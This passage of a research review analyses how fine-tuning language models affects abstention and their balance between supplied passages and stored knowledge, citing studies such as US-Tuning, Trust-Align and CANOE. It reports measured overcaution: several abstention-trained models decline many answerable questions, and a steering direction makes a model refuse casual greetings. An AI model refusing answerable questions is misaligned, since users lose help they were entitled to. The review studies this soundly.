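Li and colleagues also divide MMLU into known and unknown questions. Accuracy fell from 57.13% to 56.07% on the 2,439 known questions and rose from 34.37% to 45.63% on the 9,115 unknown ones. If "unknown" means that the model lacks the answer, this looks like what greater faithfulness should produce. The model would recall slightly less, and the whole gain would come from declining about 1,000 more questions that it could not answer.

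Judging by the group sizes, "known" probably means that the subject was in the training data, not that the model had the answer in its weights. Zhang and colleagues split MMLU into 2,439 test questions on subjects that also appear in their training data and 9,155 on other subjects. The first group here is the same size, and the size of the second differs by a single digit.

On this reading, every "unknown" question still has a correct option, and the model may well know it. Answering more of these questions correctly would raise the score, but that would reflect better recall or test-taking, not a better ability to recognize what it doesn't know. If the score instead counts refusals as correct, the model also gains points for declining questions it could have answered. In either case, a rise from 34.37% to 45.63% does not show that the questions the model declines are ones it could not answer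 before tuning.

The score on the last test, CoCoNot, changed by only about one question in 302. CoCoNot centres on requests that a model should not simply carry out, for example because they are incomplete or rest on a false assumption, so a lower rate of compliance is better. It also has a contrasting set of acceptable requests, for which a higher rate is better. Li and colleagues treat a higher rate as an improvement, which would be right only for the contrasting set, but this matters little here because the change is so small.

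### From general questions to contexts

Li and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They took a model trained to say "I don't know" on general questions, without any contexts, and tested it on ASQA. It declined 61.1% of the unknown questions, only 2.8 percentage points more than untuned Llama 2. The training had barely improved the model's ability to detect, or at least report, missing information in a passage.

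Adding stage two raised the rate to 80.8%. Stage two consists of ordinary HotpotQA questions with instructions about things like length and format, so it teaches the model nothing about recognizing when it can't answer. The 20-point rise must therefore come mostly from the model following the prompt more closely. Before stage two, the model could evidently detect many of the insufficient contexts but didn't answer "Not Provided".

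After the same second stage, a model that had first learned to label contexts reached 93.0%, 12.2 points more than the honesty-trained model's 80.8%, so practice with contexts still helps. The honesty training's contribution to the 80.8% is less clear, because untuned Llama 2 could already distinguish sufficient from insufficient contexts to some extent. The second stage alone might have produced much of the same improvement.

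One explanation that fits these results is that, to abstain correctly, a model needs a signal that information is missing and must act on that signal when the instructions require it. The source of the signal differs between contextual and general question answering, but following a conditional instruction is much the same in both, and stage two trains the model to follow such instructions.

Transfer could then occur without the "metacapacity" that Li and colleagues propose. Kang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make Llama 2 abstain according to how unfamiliar a question is, so the weights hold some usable signal. A model that had learned to follow conditional instructions might use that signal when a prompt says "answer only if you know". If US-Tuning mainly improves instruction-following, it should reduce hallucination on general questions when the prompt asks the model to abstain,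 but do little when the prompt contains only the question, whereas a general ability to recognise uncertainty should help in both cases.

### Later evidence on a shared ability to abstain

There seems to be no published replication or critique of US-Tuning, but several later studies are relevant to whether the different kinds of abstention should be grouped together. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention to individual training examples, summarises earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to new domains.

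Kirichenko and colleagues compared models at different stages of post-training on two kinds of missing information. In one set of school mathematics problems, the prompt lacked a necessary detail, much as an insufficient context does. Models that solved more of the ordinary problems also abstained more reliably on these. The other set consisted of questions about facts too recent for the models' weights to contain, and on this set more accurate models were worse at abstaining. Post-training improved abstention in general, but not on questions with an underspecified context. If one ability governed all these cases, abstention should have improved or declined on all of them together. However, these relationships are only correlations across a few models, and the two sets differ in much more than whether the information is missing from the prompt or from the weights.

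Even within general question answering, training can reduce one type of error but not another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers based on an association with the question's subject from those with no such link. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unlinked errors, while still answering 1,000 questions it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the unlinked type, but only 28% of those that led to association-based errors. Training it on association-based errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type to only 33%. According to the paper, the model's internal states for these questions vary too much with the subject for it to learn a consistent pattern of refusal. Since refusals transferred poorly between two kinds of question without a context, we can't assume that refusals learned from passages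 will transfer well to questions answered from memory.

There is also evidence for a common mechanism, though not the one US-Tuning needs. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses question-answering tests to derive a single direction in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along it makes the model abstain. The researchers applied the same direction, without recalculating it, to other questions that call for abstention because they are subjective, ambiguous, or about recent or fast-changing facts. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98%, far more than with a random direction. Pushing the opposite way reduced it to at most 8%.

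But the same push also raised the models' abstention rate on 50 casual openers, which give no reason to abstain, from 8–14% to 64–90%. When asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model objected that there was no prior conversation or context instead of replying normally. The direction therefore seems to represent withholding an answer in general, not recognising that one doesn't know it. Fine-tuning that strengthened such a mechanism would increase refusals both with and without a context.

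Results from the Minecraft benchmark look more like a general increase in refusal than better recognition of unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested two versions of Trust-Align, which were trained to abstain when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Their scoring accepts answers from either the documents or the model's own knowledge. The smaller version correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, and the larger one declined 89.7%, up from 57.0%. But they attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%.

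Of the answerable questions that the smaller version attempted, it got 52.2% right, compared with 50.3% before the training. The larger version got 57.4% right, down from 60.5%. Both versions gave up about the same share of their right answers as of their wrong ones. If the training had taught them to tell which answers they could get right, they should have dropped mainly wrong ones, and accuracy on the rest should have risen well above its original level. Together, these figures imply that the smaller version's correct answers fell from at least 40% of the answerable questions to 23%, and the larger version's from at least 48% to 25%.

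Part of this loss is expected, since the training taught the models to withhold answers they knew only from memory. Abstain-R1, whose training used no retrieved documents, scored 44.9% overall on the same benchmark, below the 49.1% of the model it was built from, largely because it too withheld answers, declining answerable questions that other models got right.

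## What tuning for one setting does to the other

Trust-Align's abstention training led to fewer correct answers, and other kinds of training could involve a similar trade-off. Fine-tuning that makes a model rely more on supplied passages might weaken its use of stored knowledge, and methods that strengthen recall might make it ignore passages. Several groups have measured these effects, mostly by counting correct answers rather than checking whether the model abstains when it should.

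### Training with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tuned the same base models on two versions of about 29,000 examples. One version contained only instructions and responses. The other also included relevant passages, each placed before the sentence of the response it supported. In both cases the models learned to predict only the response.

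The next table shows each model's results on test questions that came with passages. The last column covers just one of the 11 test sets. Its passages contradict what models usually learn in training.

| Base model | Average over 11 sets (%): trained without → with passages | Contradicting passages (%): trained without → with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
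| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

Training with passages helped most, and most consistently, where the passage contradicted what the model had memorized. Results varied elsewhere. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse on Natural Questions after this training (46.2% compared with 48.0%), and Qwen lost almost 6 points on HotpotQA.

When the test supplied no passages, the models trained with them did worse on average. Lee and colleagues show this only in a chart, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the cost. They repeated the training with LoRA and averaged the scores over tests with and without passages. The model trained with passages averaged 52.9%. A system that used this model for questions with passages and the other model for the rest averaged 54.5%. Both figures rely on the same model whenever there is a passage, so the difference must come from the questions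 without one. If the two kinds of test count equally, training with passages cost

$$2 \times (54.5 - 52.9) = 3.2 \text{ points}$$

on questions without passages. This is only approximate. The same arithmetic puts the benefit on questions with passages at 8.6 points, while the scores for the individual sets imply about 2.7.

Both stages of US-Tuning also use only questions with passages, although Li and colleagues used far fewer of them. If the effect is similar, their model would recall slightly less on general questions, regardless of what it had learned about abstaining.

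Lee and colleagues also recorded which part of the input received the most attention as the Llama 3.1 models produced each token of a response. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with passages, compared with 23.6% in the model trained without them. The model's own earlier output received the most attention for 31.7% and 51.1% of tokens, respectively. Adding a passage to a question also changed internal activations much more in the model trained with passages. The average cosine similarity between its activations with and without a passage was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the model trained without passages.

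The tendency to use supplied material carried over to images. Lee and colleagues built image-describing models on both versions of Llama 3.1. On a test that heavily penalised invented details, the model built on the version trained with passages scored 74.2 and the other scored 55.7. But an image is also a supplied source, so this result doesn't show whether a model becomes more reliable when it has only its memory.

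### Losing old facts or learning fewer new ones

The lower scores without passages may have arisen because training with passages damaged the model's stored knowledge, or because training without them taught the other model more new facts.

To separate these, Lee and colleagues made a false version of the training data. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer and an invented passage of about 100 words to support it. They then trained four models, one for each combination of true or false answers with or without passages, and tested them on 1,000 of the facts.

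The model trained on false answers without passages forgot more of what it had known and learned more of the falsehoods than the one that also saw the false passages. This makes sense because a model that can read the answer in a passage has less need to store it in its weights. Both models trained with passages also did better whenever the test supplied a passage, whether it was true or false.

Much of the gap on questions without passages could therefore come from facts that the model tuned without passages learned during tuning. Lee and colleagues compare the tuned models with each other, not with the base model, so it is unclear whether training with passages makes a model lose any stored knowledge. Both kinds of training led to almost the same scores on seven tests of general language understanding, at 68.4% and 68.2%.

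The result also suggests a way to limit the harm that Gekhman and colleagues, among others, found when they fine-tuned models on unfamiliar facts using questions and answers without sources. If the training data included a source for each fact, the model might learn the task without storing the facts. This would not help a developer who wants the model to remember the facts.

Another comparison supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues trained one Llama 3.1 model to predict only the responses and another to predict the passages as well. The second model's average score with passages was lower (55.9% against 61.5%), as was its score on contradicting passages (47.0% against 72.3%). Without passages, it did at least as well as the first. Training a model to reproduce passages seems to encourage it to memorise their content instead of learning to read answers from them.

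### Strengthening a model's use of memory

In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse effect. They tested five methods meant to make Llama 2 Chat answer more accurately from what it learned in training, without retraining it. DoLa, CD and ICD change how the model chooses its next word by comparing its predictions with those of a less reliable source, such as its own earlier layers or a smaller model. ITI and TruthX steer the model's internal activations, much as Simhi and colleagues did.

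Bi and colleagues tested how well the model used its context by giving it false facts and a question that takes several steps to answer. In one prompt, they stated that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German, then asked for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. To answer "German", the model has to supply from its training the facts that Joan Lee was married to Stan Lee and was an American citizen.

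The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. CD is missing because Bi and colleagues used it only with the larger version.

| Method | Multiple-choice questions on TruthfulQA (%) | FActScore (%) | Questions with false facts answered as the context implies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 62.4 | 51.9 |
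| TruthX | 54.2 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

TruthX gained the most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and lost the most on questions with false facts. Its FActScore rose by only 1.5 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the four methods tested reduced the score on questions with false facts from 78.3% to between 55.2% and 64.3%.

ITI lost 16.6 points on the questions with false facts and gained nothing on either accuracy measure in the table, so these results are not a simple trade-off between two abilities. The questions require several steps of reasoning, so a method that disrupts reasoning would lower the score even if the model did not rely more on memory. Still, Bi and colleagues found that the methods made the remembered answer more probable and the answer from the context less probable, which suggests that greater reliance on memory was at least part of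 the cause.

All the supplied facts that conflict with the model's memory in this test are counterfactual or outdated. When the model rejects the claim that German is the official language of the United States, a method designed to prevent false statements may be working as intended. The results would be more worrying if the model had also ignored accurate corrections to its own mistakes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The methods change how a model runs rather than how it learns, so the experiment does not show what fine-tuning would do.

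In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek and colleagues found that a model's reliance on contexts that conflict with its memory first rises during instruction tuning and then falls. According to the summary in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), they attribute the fall to the many training examples whose answers the model already knows, because training on these reinforces its reliance on memory.

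Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning keeps only claims the model already knows, so it could make the model pay less attention to context. Becker and colleagues tested factual accuracy without passages, so their results would not reveal this effect. The risk is probably greatest for training examples that include a passage the model doesn't need, because examples without a passage give the model nothing to ignore.

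The mix of training examples matters too. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depend on text the user supplies. Its explanation for the loss of context-awareness is that models trained on such data learn to give user-supplied text less weight.

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed a related loss in LLaMA 7B. They first tuned the model on tasks that required it to use a passage, then on general instructions, leaving out every example with a context. The second round of tuning raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness to the passage from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and on questions that call for full-sentence answers. In the opposite order, tuning a chat model on passage-based tasks lowered its instruction-following score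 by 37.9%. These results show that a model can quickly lose a skill that its latest training data do not exercise, although they do not measure recall of facts.

### Training models to follow the context

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* that training for context-faithfulness did not reduce accuracy on questions without a passage. A loss would be expected if relying on context and relying on memory compete. Their method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions with passages written by GPT-4o. Half the passages contain a deliberately false answer, so the model can't earn full reward from memory.

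For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, a full-sentence answer and a short answer. The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 1 point:

- The short answer exactly matches the one in the passage.
- The model can still find the right short answer when the full-sentence answer replaces the passage.
- The output has the required format.

Si and colleagues also used the same 10,000 questions for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The first two columns use the same questions with different passages.

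| Version | False passages (%) | True passages (%) | Retrieved passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58.2 | 59.3 | 44.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 59.9 | 21.0 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 51.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model better at following false passages but cut its accuracy on retrieved passages by more than half. The passages in the training data always contained the answer, so the model may have learned to look only there. When a retrieved passage lacks the answer, the model has to use its memory to answer correctly. Alternatively, it may have become worse at handling long and noisy text. CANOE used the same questions without this drop in accuracy. For Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score on retrieved passages only from 45.3% to 41.7%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the training method and the model, as well as on the data.

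Si and colleagues tested whether CANOE reduced what the models could recall by giving them the science questions from FaithEval without any passages. They report that accuracy held up. However, the questions are easy (GPT-4o gets nearly all of them right), so a model could lose many obscure or half-remembered facts and still do well.

About three quarters of the improvement did not require training on false passages. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, Llama's average accuracy on tasks with short answers rose from 51.9% before tuning to 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method.

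CANOE does not teach abstention, since every training question has an answer in its passage. One test question was what Greeks say when they break plates. Untuned Qwen replied that the passages did not specifically mention this. After CANOE tuning, it cited an episode of the sitcom *Three's Company* in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and suggested that the phrase might be common in Greek culture. Si and colleagues count the first reply as wrong and the second as right. The second is more useful, but it draws a conclusion about a country's customs from a sitcom. It also includes the claim that "Opa!" often expresses joy, which may well have come from the model's memory.

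*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same goal to the model's written reasoning. A second model checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. If it finds an unsupported sentence, the training software cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the last supported sentence. Training penalizes the whole response if the final answer is wrong; otherwise, it rewards supported sentences and penalizes unsupported ones.

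FaithRL, a training method, raised the share of answers that the passage supported from 66.2% to 79.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. For Qwen3 1.7B, it raised the share only from 90.1% to 91.5%, but rewarding just the final answer lowered the share to 81.8%. Rewarding correct answers can evidently make a model less faithful to its context, because the model may reach the right answer from memory or by faulty reasoning.

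Nie and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek model on TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 34.6% to 39.7%. Its answers therefore became more truthful as well as more faithful to context, whereas TruthX, which did best on this test, improved truthfulness but reduced faithfulness. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single small model. That model also improved from 75.6% to 85.8% on school mathematics, so better general reasoning may explain the gain. Training the same model to imitate a larger one produced a higher TruthfulQA score, 41.1%.

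### Removing recall on purpose

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from memorising facts. Before pre-training, they replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", but kept numbers and dates. Each name has the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can learn to follow who did what, but it can't easily connect facts about the same person across documents.

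At test time, software replaces the names in the question and passage, then restores them in the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones that had the same design and amount of training. They fine-tuned both kinds on each test's training questions. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they pre-trained on 20 billion word-pieces.

| Test | Ordinary pre-training (%) | Pre-training with placeholders (%) |
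|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no passage | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| LAMA, with passage | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, no passage | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, with passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |

The model gained about 7 points when given a passage and lost 26–30 without one. Part of the loss comes from the method itself. If the answer is a name that isn't in the question, the software has no placeholder from which to restore it, so the model would fail even if its weights contained some trace of the fact.

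The results with retrieved passages are more informative about hallucination. For models pre-trained on 10 billion word-pieces, placeholders raised the TriviaQA score from 52.8% to 63.4% and the abstention rate from 10% to 17%. The score rose more when the search had missed the relevant passage (from 54.3 to 62.7) than when it had found it (from 86.1 to 89.4). A model without memorized facts to draw on seems less likely to give an unsupported answer when the passage is poor.

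Some of this benefit may come from hiding the names at test time, which stops a model from using what it remembers about them. Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied how and when they applied the placeholders. But the models are small by current standards, and the change affects pre-training, so the results show that suppressing recall can improve the use of context, but not that fine-tuning must weaken one to improve the other. ParamMute, which suppresses selected layers of an already trained model, had a milder form of the same drawback.

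### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The prompt shows whether a passage has been supplied, so a model could in principle read carefully when there is one and recall facts when there isn't. The question is whether training can teach a single model to do both.

Lee and colleagues mixed training examples with and without passages, keeping the total number fixed. As the share with passages rose, the model generally did better on questions with passages and slightly worse on those without. An even mix gave the best balance. They also trained two separate models and sent each question to one or the other, depending on whether it came with a passage. This system averaged 56.7% over both kinds of test, compared with 55.6% for a single model trained on a mixture.

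The 1.1-point difference is small, and it may overstate how much combining the abilities hurts performance. Each specialised model trained on the full number of examples of its own kind, while the evenly mixed model trained on only half as many of each, so some of the difference could come from the extra training. Serving two models need not take many more resources either, since routing also beat mixing when the models differed only in their LoRA weights (54.5% compared with 53.0%).

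*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* describes a similar switch within one model. During training, a marker identifies the examples that depend on a supplied context. Adding the marker to a prompt later makes the model pay more attention to the context. This also suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem, because the same weights can support either behaviour if the model learns when to use each.

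Training on better examples can also help. Wu and colleagues started with a model tuned on a mixture of general instructions and passage-based tasks. They had it write several responses to each prompt, scored them for instruction following, faithfulness and task performance, and trained it further on the best ones. With 8,000 of these examples, faithfulness improved by up to 18.8% over training on the mixture alone, and instruction following did not get worse.

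Routing questions by whether a passage is present would send a question to the context-trained model even if the passage lacked the answer and the other model remembered it. Lee and colleagues assume that the passages are relevant and reliable. They found that the advantage of training with passages shrank as they supplied more passages, perhaps because the extra ones were distracting.

A more basic conflict remains when the passage and the model's memory disagree. A user who wants the truth needs the model to follow accurate passages and resist false ones. Training with CANOE made Qwen 2.5 14B worse at telling the two apart. Before training, the model gave the passage's answer for 61.4% of questions with true passages and 47.3% of the same questions with false ones. After training, it did so for 88.5% and 87.4%.

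Whether this helps the user depends on how reliable the passages are. Let $r$ be the share of passages that are true. Training adds 27.1 correct answers for every 100 questions with true passages. For every 100 with false passages, it adds 40.1 answers that repeat the falsehood, and so loses at most that many correct ones. The trained model is certain to give more true answers overall if

$$27.1\,r > 40.1\,(1-r), \quad \text{or} \quad r > 60\%$$

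A system that searches well-edited sources should easily meet this condition. One that searches the open web for disputed claims might not.

Untuned models with more knowledge appear to be better at judging when to follow a passage. OpenAI's o1 gave the passage's answer for 89.7% of questions with true passages and 57.9% with false ones, and GPT-4o for 79.6% and 42.7%. But a model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would show the same kind of gap, since its memory would usually agree with the true ones. A better test uses accurate passages that correct the model's mistakes and false passages that contradict what it knows. Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B come close to this. The model followed accurate passages that conflicted with its memory far more often than false ones. Such figures depend heavily on prompts and scoring, though. Llama 3 8B gave the passage's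 answer to 26.2% of the simple questions with false passages, while Si and colleagues found a rate of 69.7% for its instruction-tuned version.
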